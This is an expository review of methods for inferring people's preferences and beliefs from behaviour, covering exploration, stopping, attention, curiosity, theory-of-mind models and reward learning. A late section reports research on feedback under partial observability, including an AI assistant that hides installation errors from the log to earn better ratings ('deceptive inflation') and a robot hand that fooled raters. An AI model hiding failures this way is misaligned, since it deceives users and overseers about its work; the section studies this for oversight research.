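Psychologists distinguish two ways of exploring. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes directed exploration as favouring more informative options, as if adding an "information bonus" to their value. In random exploration, people's choices become more variable, so they sometimes try an option by chance. In a softmax model, directed exploration adds to the expected utility of the less familiar option, while random exploration lowers α.

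In 2014 Robert Wilson and four colleagues introduced an experiment that separates actions taken to gather information from a preference for unfamiliar options. Participants played two slot machines. The experimenters dictated the first four plays, so that participants saw either two results from each machine or three from one and one from the other. Participants then had either one free play or six. They had the same information before the first free play in both cases, but they could use what they learned from that play only if they had six.

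Participants chose the less familiar machine more often when they had six plays left than when they had fewer. They also chose the machine with the lower average more often, even when they had seen each machine twice. Liking novelty or disliking unknown odds would not explain why the number of remaining plays mattered.

Later studies suggest that the two kinds of exploration have different causes. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) used magnetic stimulation to inhibit an area at the front of the brain, which reduced directed exploration but left random exploration intact. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* links directed exploration to how much less certain a person is about one option than the other, and random exploration to how uncertain they are about the options overall.

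People who care less about future rewards have less reason to explore, and a study of temporal discounting found that they did less directed exploration. But the correlation came mainly from games with one free play, where the information was useless. These participants may simply have disliked the less familiar machine.

*Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* reports that people did less directed exploration when they had to choose quickly. One value of α may therefore not fit all of a person's choices. If α is estimated from early choices, when people are exploring at random, it will understate how reliably they choose once they explore less.

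### Inferring rewards from someone who is still learning

When people always choose their favourite option, an observer learns which one they like best but not by how much. The choices they made while still learning which option they preferred can reveal more. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied an observer who sees which options a learner tries but never sees the payoffs. They call this the inverse bandit problem.

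One of the learners they consider is a program that tries all its options equally often and drops those that seem clearly worse. After t tries of each, it drops any option whose average payoff is below the best average by at least

2 · √(2 · log(T) / t)

where T is the total number of choices it will make and log is the natural logarithm. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose T is 10,000. If the program drops an option after 500 tries, the observer can infer that it is worse than the best option by about 0.38. If the program takes 2,000 tries to drop it, the difference is only about 0.19. The longer the program hesitates, the closer the options must be.

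Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any observer can learn. If the learner is expected to try an inferior option n times, no observer can keep the average error below 1/(16√n) in both of two situations that are hard to tell apart. That is about 0.03 for 4 tries and 0.006 for 100. Even an observer who saw the payoffs would have only n results from which to estimate the average, so a learner who quickly abandons bad options leaves little evidence of how bad they were.

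Guo and colleagues give methods for the program above and for another that adds a bonus to options it has tried less often. The methods' errors shrink as fast as this limit allows. Simulations, including some based on battery-charging and gene-expression data, support the results.

But these methods require the observer to know the learner's rule. Some learners try everything at random for a fixed period and then stick with whatever did best. They stop exploring at the same point whatever the payoffs are, so the observer can't tell how much worse the other options were. Even for learners who respond more to payoffs, counting how often they tried each option isn't enough on its own for an accurate estimate. An observer may know the rule when software runs the experiment, but this is a much stronger assumption for people, whose exploration changes with time pressure and the number of choices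 left.

In many real decisions, each case also has its own features. Doctors who allocate donated livers, for example, consider each patient's condition and learn over the years which patients benefit most. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) models this kind of learner. Its algorithm starts with a guess about the true rewards and the learner's initial beliefs. It then simulates results the learner might have seen and the beliefs those results would have produced, favouring beliefs that fit the learner's choices. It uses these simulations to improve the guess, then repeats the process.

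The algorithm can therefore estimate both how the learner's beliefs changed and what the learner was trying to achieve. But it attributes changes in behaviour to learning, so if doctors came to care more about fairness and less about survival, it could wrongly infer that they had learned something new about medicine.

*IBCB* (2024) uses a simpler calculation for experts who update their approach after each batch of cases. In one test of how well it reproduced an expert's choices, it scored about 0.84 out of 1, against 0.82 for a competing method. The scores varied by about 0.03 between runs, so the difference is weak evidence that *IBCB* was more accurate.

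### What stopping reveals

Gathering information in stages also involves a trade-off. A doctor who orders more tests is less likely to make a mistake, but delays treatment. An observer who sees when the doctor stops ordering tests can work out how the doctor weighs errors against further testing.

Suppose the doctor initially thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. Each test is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the doctor considers both kinds of misdiagnosis equally bad. The doctor keeps testing until the results for one diagnosis outnumber those for the other by a certain margin.

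| Lead at which the doctor stops | Average number of tests | Chance of misdiagnosis | How bad an error must be, relative to one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 20% | 3 to 14 times |
| 2 | 2.9 | 5.9% | 14 to 44 times |
| 3 | 4.8 | 1.5% | 44 to 154 times |

For example, waiting for a lead of 2 instead of 1 takes 1.94 more tests on average and lowers the chance of error by 14.1 percentage points. The extra testing is worthwhile only if an error is at least 1.94/0.141, or about 14, times as bad as a test. If the doctor diagnoses the disease after a lead of 1 but rules it out only after a lead of 3, the observer can infer that the doctor considers a missed case worse than a false alarm.

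In *Inverse Active Sensing*, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020) developed a more general method, which applies to doctors who can choose between several tests. It estimates how much a doctor minds misdiagnosing each disease, failing to decide before a deadline, and using each test. The deadline might be a medical complication, which is more likely with some diseases and some tests, so the absence of a complication is also evidence about which disease the patient has.

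For each set of preferences, the method calculates the best next step at every credence the doctor might have. It assumes that the doctor usually takes that step, as in softmax choice, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each set of preferences is, given the tests and diagnoses.

Jarrett and van der Schaar tested the method on simulated doctors. One doctor considered one kind of error three times as bad as the other, and after 300 cases the preferences that the method inferred as most probable matched the doctor's true ones. In another simulation, the method detected that one hospital, unlike others, favoured one of two tests for the same disease.

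Jarrett and van der Schaar also simulated a short-sighted doctor, who looked only one step ahead and needed more confidence for some diagnoses than for others. When they fitted a model of a perfect planner to this doctor, the differences in required confidence looked like differences in how bad the doctor considered each error. They present such estimates as what a doctor effectively prioritises, which may be enough for checking whether a hospital follows medical guidelines. The estimates are less useful for learning what the doctor cares about, because a doctor who learned to plan ahead would behave differently without any change in values.

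The method also assumes that both the observer and the doctor know how accurate the tests are. Suppose the doctor in the table considers an error 15 times as bad as a test, but wrongly thinks each test is 90% accurate. The doctor will stop at a lead of 1, and the observer will conclude that the doctor considers an error at most 14 times as bad as a test.

### Attention that the observer cannot see

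An observer can see a doctor order a test, but usually not how carefully the doctor reads the results. Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that ordinary data on choices don't separate what people want from what they perceive. For example, a shopper who buys the more expensive of two identical products may not have compared the prices.

In economists' models of rational inattention, people choose how much to notice by weighing the benefit of better decisions against the effort. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, gave two conditions for testing whether any such model fits someone's choices. To apply the test, the observer needs to know the true state on each occasion and the utility of each outcome, but not what the person noticed.

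The first, no improving action switches, comes from work by Caplin and Daniel Martin. It requires that whenever a person tends to choose an act, no other act would have been better on average on those same occasions. In symbols, for every chosen act a and every alternative b,

Σ P(a, s) · u(a, s) ≥ Σ P(a, s) · u(b, s)

where the sums run over the states s, P(a, s) is how often the person chooses a when the state is s, as a share of all occasions, and u(a, s) is the utility of a in that state.

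An observer who doesn't know the utilities can use this condition to narrow them down. Suppose a woman makes the following choices over a year.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Carries an umbrella | 20% of days | 30% of days |
| Leaves it at home | 5% of days | 45% of days |

On the days when she carried the umbrella, she would have lost 0.20 · w in total by leaving it and lost 0.50 · k by carrying it, so w/k is at least 2.5. On the days when she left it, she lost 0.05 · w and would have lost 0.50 · k by carrying it, so w/k is at most 10. The observer can work out these bounds without knowing whether she read a forecast, looked at the sky or asked a neighbour.

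However, the range is correct only if she drew the right conclusions from whatever she saw. If she thought rain was twice as likely as it really was, the range would be 1.25 to 5.

The condition that Caplin and Dean added, no improving attention cycles, compares decisions with different stakes. Let G(i, j) be the highest expected utility the person could get in decision i with the information they gathered for decision j. For any sequence of J decisions,

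G(1, 1) + G(2, 2) + … + G(J, J) ≥ G(1, 2) + G(2, 3) + … + G(J, 1)

Under this condition, the person can't do better overall by swapping information among decisions. Someone who studies a €5 purchase closely and barely looks at a €500 one would usually fail this test. Caplin and Dean proved that choices meet both conditions exactly when they fit some model in which information has a cost and the person gathers and uses it optimally.

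### Experiments on attention

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested these conditions by showing people screens of 100 red and blue balls. In one experiment, 52 participants had to say, with no time limit, whether each screen had 49 or 51 red balls. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $40. This made it reasonable to treat utility as proportional to points.

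Participants were right 67% of the time when the prize was 5 points and 75% of the time when it was 95. With the information they gathered, the two decisions were worth a total of 5 · 0.67 + 95 · 0.75, or 74.6 points. If they had swapped the information, the total would have been 5 · 0.75 + 95 · 0.67, or 67.4, so the combined choices meet the condition on attention. The additional 8 percentage points of accuracy would have added 0.4 points for the smaller prize and added 7.6 for the larger one. Participants made the extra effort only for the larger prize, which implies that the effort was equivalent to losing between 0.4 and 7.6 points.

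When each participant's data were analyzed separately, 81% of participants showed no significant violation of either condition. The test is fairly easy to pass, because it mainly requires that accuracy not fall as the prize rises. But the experiment shows that people pay more attention when being right matters more to them.

Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments produced a pattern that would confuse an observer who ignored attention. Its 28 participants faced two problems in random order. One problem was a choice between a certain 50 points and a gamble. In one version, the gamble paid 40 points if there were 49 red balls and 55 if there were 51. Careful counting could gain participants only 5 points, so many took the certain option. The other problem added a third option, which paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. This made counting worthwhile, and participants who found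 51 red balls had a reason to choose the gamble.

Across all versions, when there were 51 red balls, participants chose the gamble 28% of the time without the third option and 56% with it. Under softmax choice with fixed utilities and beliefs, adding an option can only reduce how often people choose the others. An observer using that model would have to conclude that people liked the gamble more when the third option was available.

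The best-known model of attention costs also failed. In this model, the cost of information is proportional to how much it reduces uncertainty, as measured by Shannon entropy, a standard quantity in information theory. With two equally likely states and the same prize r for a correct answer in each, the model predicts that

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−r/κ))

where κ is the cost of information. This is the softmax formula, with 1/κ in place of α. An accuracy of 67% for 5 points implies that κ is about 7.1, and the model then predicts over 99.99% accuracy for 95 points. The actual figure was 75%.

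An observer who assumed a constant α and didn't know the prizes would infer from these accuracies that participants valued the larger prize only about 1.6 times as much as the smaller one. If participants wanted the money and maximised expected utility, the larger prize was worth 19 times as much to them. Participants also made more mistakes when the number of red balls was close to the dividing line between two answers. The entropy model can't explain this because it treats all states as equally easy to distinguish.

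In other models, people have a fixed capacity for attention, so a larger prize can't make them more accurate. In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) derived a test of this assumption and applied it to earlier experiments. The assumption clearly failed when people judged the colours of balls, identified the most common shape or counted dots. It did not clearly fail when they judged angles, perhaps because trying harder doesn't help much with that task. An observer can therefore learn little about how much people care by looking at how accurately they judge angles.

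*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) uses Caplin and Dean's conditions to study people who gather evidence in stages. The observer sees the true state and the final decision, but not the evidence or how reliable it was. The observer must watch the same person in several situations where errors have different costs but gathering evidence costs the same. The inferred costs must make the person's approach in each situation at least as good there as the approaches they used in the others. Usually a range of costs meets this requirement, and the range narrows as the observer sees more situations.

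### Wanting to know for its own sake

So far, people have gathered information only to make better choices. But they also look up answers to trivia questions and watch election results long after voting. Let v be the utility of knowing something for its own sake, which may be positive or negative. A person then seeks information if

value of information + v ≥ cost of getting it

An observer who ignores v will overestimate how much a curious person cares about the decision, and may wrongly conclude that someone who avoids bad news doesn't care about the decision at all.

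Experimenters can study how much people value information for its own sake by offering information that has no practical use. In a 2016 study by Daniel Bennett and four colleagues, participants gave up part of their possible winnings to learn the result of a lottery early, although they couldn't influence it and would soon find out anyway. In a 2009 study by Min Jeong Kang and colleagues, people spent scarce tokens or extra time to learn the answers to trivia questions, especially those they were curious about.

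Whether people want to know can depend on what they expect to learn. Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff reported in 2017 that participants were more likely to pay for an early lottery result when the prize was larger. They also offered participants a blood test for two kinds of herpes virus and let them pay to avoid it. Participants were three times as likely to avoid the test for the more feared kind. If people cared only about how useful information is, we would expect the opposite, since knowing about a more serious disease is usually more useful.

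Outside the laboratory, people also avoid information. In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2016) found that investors logged into their accounts 9.5% less often after the stock market fell. They also paid less attention when the market was expected to be volatile, when news might be most useful. Some investors may have decided not to trade, and so had less reason to look. Either way, it would be a mistake to infer from fewer logins that they had stopped caring about their savings.

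Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, is a stronger example. A genetic test can show whether someone at risk will develop it, but Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey reported in 2013 that few people at risk took the test before they had symptoms. Those who hadn't taken it made decisions such as when to retire much as if they did not have the disease, while people who knew they had it behaved very differently. The test result would therefore have changed important choices, but many people still preferred not to know it.

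People may also avoid information to protect their opinion of themselves. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, one group knew they could either take $6 and leave another person with $1, or take $5 and give the other person $5. In this group, 74% chose the equal split. A second group did not know whether taking $6 would hurt or help the other person. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% chose not to. An observer who assumed that people always accept free, useful information would conclude that those who didn't click didn't care about the other person. But the first group's choices suggest that many of them would have given up a dollar if they had known that taking $6 would hurt the other person.

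An observer can separate curiosity from usefulness by offering the same information before and after the person commits to a choice. Suppose the woman with the umbrella would give up 0.9 units of utility for a perfect forecast while she can still decide, and 0.2 once she has left the umbrella at home and can't go back. If curiosity is equally strong in both cases, the forecast's usefulness accounts for the difference of 0.7, which matches the earlier calculation.

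The 0.2 measures only curiosity if the forecast has no other use after she commits. If the forecast would also help her decide whether to walk or take the bus, part of the 0.2 is practical value. Lotteries are better for measuring curiosity because experimenters can make sure that knowing the result early has no practical use. Curiosity may also depend on whether the person can act. Someone might want to hear about a coming storm while they can still prepare for it, but prefer not to know once it is too late.

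## Inferring beliefs and preferences together from a sequence of actions

Someone who walks around a corner to look and then turns back has made two choices, each with different information. An observer who knows what the person saw around the corner can look for beliefs and preferences that explain both choices. This can rule out explanations that fit only one of them.

The best-known example comes from Baker and colleagues. A student leaves his office to buy lunch from one of three food trucks, which sell Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food. The campus has two parking spots, and one may be empty. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean truck. People who watched an animation of this walk judged that he liked Mexican food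 best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, which was not on campus that day.

### From a plan to a walk and back again

Baker and colleagues model the student's decisions as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes how someone plans step by step when they see only part of the world. The model specifies the possible states, the available actions and their effects, the utilities, and what the student can see from each place. Here the states are what could be in the far spot: the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

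The student starts with a credence in each state and uses Bayes' rule to update it whenever he sees something new. He sees whatever is in his line of sight, so his credence that the Lebanese truck is there rises to almost 1 when he gets behind the building. In the earlier version of the model, from *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), it does not quite reach 1 because there is a small chance that he overlooks something in plain view.

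The student then chooses the plan with the highest expected utility. A plan's utility is the utility of the meal minus 1 for each step. Suppose a Mexican meal has a utility of 60, a Korean one 40 and a Lebanese one 20. The Korean truck is 4 steps away, so going straight there gives a utility of 36. He can see the far spot after walking 8 steps, and from there it is 4 more steps to that spot or 6 back to the Korean truck. Looking first therefore gives a utility of 48 if the Mexican truck is there (60 − 8 − 4) and 26 if it isn't (40 − 8 − 6). He should look if his credence in the Mexican truck being there is above about 45%.

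To work backwards, the observer considers many pairs of initial credences and utilities, and scores each by how well it predicts the walk:

P(b₀, U | walk) ∝ P(passes the Korean truck | b₀, U) · P(turns back | b₁, U) · P(b₀, U)

Here U stands for the student's utilities, b₀ for his initial credences and b₁ for his credences after he sees the far spot. The first two probabilities on the right come from softmax choice.

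Suppose the observer considers three possible favourite trucks and three possible initial beliefs, and thinks all nine pairs equally likely. The student's favourite truck has a utility of 60, his second choice 40 and his last choice 20. His second choice is the Korean truck, or the Lebanese truck if the Korean one is his favourite. He gives a probability of 80% to what he expects in the far spot and 10% to each alternative. With a reliability parameter α of 0.3, the probabilities of the whole walk are as follows.

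| Favourite truck | Expected the Mexican truck | Expected the Lebanese truck | Expected an empty spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Lebanese | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Korean | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When the student has passed the Korean truck but not yet turned back, the Mexican and Lebanese trucks each have a 47% probability of being his favourite. After he turns back, the probability for the Mexican truck rises to 88%, and the probability that he had expected to find that truck rises from 45% to 78%.

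An observer who assumed that the student knew what was behind the building would have to call the detour a mistake, because no preference would make it sensible. The observer would then consider the Mexican and Korean trucks equally likely to be the student's favourite, at 49% each.

The result also depends on what the observer thought beforehand. If the Mexican truck rarely comes to campus, the observer might start with only a 10% probability that the student expected it. After the same walk, the probability that he expected it is 44% instead of 78%, but the probability that he likes it best falls only to 78%. In this example, the observer's starting assumption affects the conclusion about the student's belief more than the one about his preference.

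All these figures assume that the utility of a Korean meal and the utility of a step don't depend on what is behind the building. If we drop that assumption and the student always chose the best act, the rescaling result implies that other credences could explain the walk equally well.

### The food-truck experiments

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this model. In their first experiment, 16 people watched walks in different layouts. For each walk, they rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. The analysis covered 73 walks and excluded five others that no rational plan could explain.

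The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of the full model and three simpler ones.

| Model | Correlation with judgements of desires | Correlation with judgements of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model that assumes true beliefs predicted the desire ratings moderately well, because people usually walk towards what they want, but it failed completely on the belief ratings. The last model only weighs cues, such as whether the student moved towards a truck, without representing beliefs or desires. It matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, although its predictions fell into two clusters and missed the variation within them. The belief ratings alone are therefore weak evidence that people reason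 about plans, but only the full model predicted both kinds of rating well, which is stronger evidence.

The figure of 0.91 also overstates the model's precision. The 73 walks fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and returning. The desire ratings differed mainly between types, and within types Baker and colleagues detected no relation between the model's predictions and the ratings. The model did predict some of the variation in belief ratings within types.

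The 2011 paper reports similar correlations, 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, over 54 walks. This doesn't count as a replication, because the design and participants match the later experiment so closely that the data are probably the same. The paper adds a comparison with a model in which the student never updates his beliefs. That model's correlations were only 0.61 and 0.39, because it could explain a change of direction only by assuming very unlikely initial beliefs.

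In the second experiment, participants knew the preferences and had to infer the state of the world. A man likes Afghan food more than Burmese and Burmese more than Colombian. The three carts stand to the north, west and east in an unknown order, and the Afghan and Burmese carts may be closed. He searches until he finds the best open cart. Suppose he looks north, goes west, and then returns north to eat. The Afghan cart must be in the west and closed. If it were in the east, he would have gone there to check whether it was open. The Burmese cart must be in the north, because if the north cart were Colombian, he would have checked the east for Burmese food before settling for it.

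Across 19 such paths, the ratings of 176 people correlated at 0.91 with the full model, 0.63 with the model with true beliefs and 0.61 with movement cues. This is better evidence for the full model than the first experiment provided, since the movement cues used 48 fitted weights and still did much worse.

Both experiments measured success by how closely the model's judgments matched those of human judges. The characters were fictional, so the results can't show whether the judges or the model would be right about a real student.

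Two features of the model limit what it can infer. It starts with nearly uniform probabilities over the beliefs and utilities the student might have. This is safer than assuming he thinks every state equally likely, but it leaves out anything the observer knows about which trucks usually come. The model also doesn't give the student a separate goal of finding things out. It can still predict that he will seek information that helps him choose lunch, such as by looking at the far spot from a nearby window before walking around the building. But if a student walked around out of curiosity, the model would probably infer that he wanted a truck he hadn't found.

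### False beliefs and temptation

People also make plans that they later abandon. Evans and colleagues combined mistaken beliefs with this kind of inconsistency in one model. They used hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies the utility of an outcome d steps away by

1 / (1 + k·d)

where k measures how strongly they favour the present. Someone like this may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

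Suppose Alice can reach a doughnut shop in 4 steps or a vegetarian café in 6, and has to pass the shop to get to the café. A doughnut gives her 10 units of utility at once and takes away 8 one step later. The café meal gives her 8, also one step later. Without discounting, the café is better, by 8 to 2. With k equal to 1, it is also better from where she starts, by 1 to 0.67. But at the shop door, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café only 2, so she goes in.

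Economists would call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. Beth, a sophisticated planner with the same tastes, foresees that she would be tempted and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. An observer who ignored temptation would conclude that Alice wanted a doughnut all along and that Beth prefers a longer walk.

Evans and colleagues' program considers different utilities, beliefs, and values of k and α, and whether the person is naive, is sophisticated or does not discount at all. If Alice knew which places were open, her path suggests that she values the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to resist the doughnut, unless her path was largely random. If she may have been mistaken, there are other explanations. For example, she may have gone to the shop's farther branch because she thought the nearer one was closed.

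Human judges gave similar explanations. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the person had accurate beliefs and had previously chosen the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path and avoiding it as the best explanation of Beth's. In another, 71 people knew nothing about the person's past choices or knowledge and wrote their own explanations for one of the two paths. They mentioned mistaken beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation explains the paths only for a narrow range of utilities.

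In a third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, taking the long route to the café. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 27 of the 50 participants (54%) agreed. A majority that small could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that people in general would favour the café. But it suggests that many people don't simply count choices, since counting would favour the doughnut shop.

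Evans and colleagues say that future work needs to check the program's inferences against something other than human judgement. If the human judges and the program both overestimated the power of temptation, their answers would match but be wrong.

### Beliefs about a changing world

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring utilities from behaviour. Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim extended it to POMDPs in 2011. Their method assumes that the person correctly understands how the world works. The observer can then calculate the person's credences from what the person has seen, and needs to infer only the utilities.

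Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) dropped that assumption in *Inverse Rational Control*. They simulated an animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and the colour of each box gives an unreliable clue about whether it contains any. The animal plans well but may be wrong about how often food appears and disappears.

Suppose an empty box has a 15% chance of gaining food at each step and a full box has a 5% chance of losing it, but the animal believes the chances are 20% and 10%. If we ignore the colours, then after the animal empties a box, its credence that the box contains food changes as follows.

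| Steps since the animal emptied the box | Animal's credence in food | Credence based on the true rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 34% | 27% |
| 3 | 44% | 37% |
| 4 | 51% | 44% |

An animal that opens the box as soon as its credence reaches 50% will do so after four steps. An observer who assumed the animal knew the true rates would think it was willing to open a box at 44%, and would underestimate how much effort opening the box takes.

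Wu and colleagues' method estimates the animal's assumptions and costs together. It starts with a guess about both, works out what the animal probably believed at each moment, uses those beliefs to improve the guess, and repeats. After 5,000 time steps, the estimates were close to the true values, and the inferred beliefs tracked the animal's actual beliefs well.

The remaining errors partly cancelled out. The method overestimated the animal's optimism about finding food, and offset this by overestimating the effort of opening a box. A second simulated animal with the fitted values behaved much like the first. The estimates therefore predict behaviour, but a different mixture of optimism and effort might predict it almost as well.

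To use the method, the observer must also know the structure of the task and everything the animal saw, and can't allow for clues that the animal misperceived. Wu and colleagues tested it only on simulated animals that planned in the way the method assumes, which real animals may not do.

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) compared many such methods in *Inverse Decision Modeling*. They found that very few allow for people who are far from ideal decision-makers, and proposed a framework that also covers people who update their beliefs in a biased way. For example, a doctor may start with accurate credences but change them too little after a test. An observer who accounts for this bias has to estimate another quantity from the same behaviour.

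### Feedback from people who saw only part of what happened

Companies train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare examples of a model's behaviour, a program uses their answers to infer what they value, and further training favours behaviour that scores well. The standard method assumes that the people giving feedback know what the model did.

That assumption can fail even for simple tasks. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) recall a 2017 case in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave good ratings when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought the hand was holding it. The program therefore learned that they liked the hand being in front of the ball, when they actually liked it grasping the ball.

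*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In one of its examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the user sees. If the log doesn't mention a program, the user can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, no attempt is worth 0 and a failure is worth −5. After seeing a silent log, the user thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance of no attempt, and so values the outcome at −0.5. If half of all attempts succeed, an assistant that shows its errors scores 0.5 on average. One that hides them scores 2.75, although it does the user no more good. Training on these scores would teach the assistant to hide errors.

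Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe a second fault, overjustification, in which the system gives up real value to make its good work visible. A doctoral student does this when they spend a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leave no time to plan the next week's. Lang and colleagues proved a result about systems trained on people's feedback when the state fully determines what those people see. If the behaviour that looks best to those people isn't truly best, it must show at least one of these two faults when compared with truly best behaviour that looks worse.

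An observer who knows what the user believed can correct some of the errors. In the example, the rating of −0.5 for a silent log is 10% of the value of a hidden failure plus 90% of the value of no attempt. If the observer knows that no attempt is worth 0, a hidden failure must be worth −5.

But other values remain unknown. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, and the user thinks both cases are equally likely. If the user values this log at 6, both kinds of success may be worth 6, or one may be worth 12 and the other 0. More ratings of this log can't show which is right, and a program that chose the wrong answer might still teach the assistant to hide errors.

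Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Even with unlimited comparisons and complete knowledge of the person's beliefs, the observer can infer only

inferred values = true values + G′ + a constant

where G′ is any possible pattern of values that averages to zero under the person's credences, whatever they see. The constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best, but G′ can. Sometimes the only possible G′ is zero, and then the feedback is enough.

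In a small test with a simulated user, Lang and colleagues compared standard training with a version that was given the user's beliefs. Standard training found the best behaviour in none of the four cases, while the other version found it in three. In one of those three, according to the theory, the feedback left more than one answer open, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck.

Real people don't have a credence for every sequence of events in a computer, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Each feature contributes to a person's rating by how much they like it multiplied by how strongly they believe it is present, and the rating is the sum of these contributions. If someone rates a video 5 when they think the hand grasped the ball and moved smoothly, and 3 when they think it grasped the ball but moved jerkily,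 then smooth movement adds 2 to the rating and grasping adds 3. If they thought every video showed both features or neither, the observer could learn only that the two together add 5.

The observer still has to find out what the person believed. Lang and Forré prove that an approximate account of those beliefs can be enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that fits the person's real beliefs and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest that large AI models could supply one, but do not test this.

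The program may also be wrong about what happened. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a program that can't see the true state and estimates it with an imperfect model. In their analysis, part of the resulting error in the inferred values shrinks as people make more comparisons, but the part caused by the imperfect model doesn't. Their guarantee applies only when errors in the program's credences fade from one step to the next. If at most half of each error carries over, the total error in the credences can't exceed twice the error added at each step. If at most nine-tenths carries over, the limit is ten times.

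### Preferences or irrationality?

The methods above allow for particular kinds of mistake, such as a false belief or a weakness for doughnuts. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer about people's preferences without knowing in advance what kinds of mistake they make.

They divide a person into a reward function, which says what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's reasoning and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour they produce together. The following descriptions all fit a person who carries an umbrella when rain is likely and leaves it at home otherwise.

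| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To stay dry without carrying an umbrella needlessly | Picks the best act |
| To get wet and to carry an umbrella needlessly | Picks the worst act |
| To do exactly what they do in each situation | Picks the best act |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |

These descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, including those the observer has not yet seen. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. If the observer assumes that the person maximises expected utility, the rescaling result still leaves many possible credences. Without that assumption, the observer can't even tell whether the person wants to be wet or dry.

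Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, gives little reason to reject the fixed habit. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A program that contains someone's planner and reward function needs only a short addition to calculate their behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no description of the person can be much simpler than their behaviour. The fixed habit is the behaviour with a short label added, so it is about as simple as any description can be.

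Favoring simpler explanations doesn't settle whether someone wants to stay dry or wants nothing and acts out of habit. The habit can be described without a long list of what the person does in all weathers, by a program that works out what someone who wanted to stay dry would do. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that taking running time into account doesn't rule out such descriptions either.

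They also argue that any description most people would accept is more complicated than these odd ones, because it must say exactly how strong each bias is. This is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that people's judgements of their own values can depend on the order of the questions. The main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because turning "wants to stay dry and picks the best act" into "wants to get wet and picks the worst act" takes only two minus signs, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

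Observers therefore need assumptions they can't infer from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and every method described so far contains some. Under softmax choice with a positive α, for example, people are more likely to choose what they want than what they don't, which rules out someone who always picks the worst act. Evans and colleagues also assume that the main departures from good planning are false beliefs, discounting and random error.

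In 2019, Rohin Shah and three colleagues tried to use weaker assumptions by training a neural network to learn how a simulated person plans, instead of specifying a bias. This required assuming either that the person was close to rational or that the observer already knew what the person wanted in some tasks. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the lost accuracy outweighed the benefit of the added flexibility.

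An observer can learn about someone's mistakes from tasks where the observer already knows what that person wants. For example, the observer could pay the student to find a particular truck, see how he searches, and use this to interpret his search for lunch. But the observer must assume that the student wants the money and that he plans both searches in the same way.

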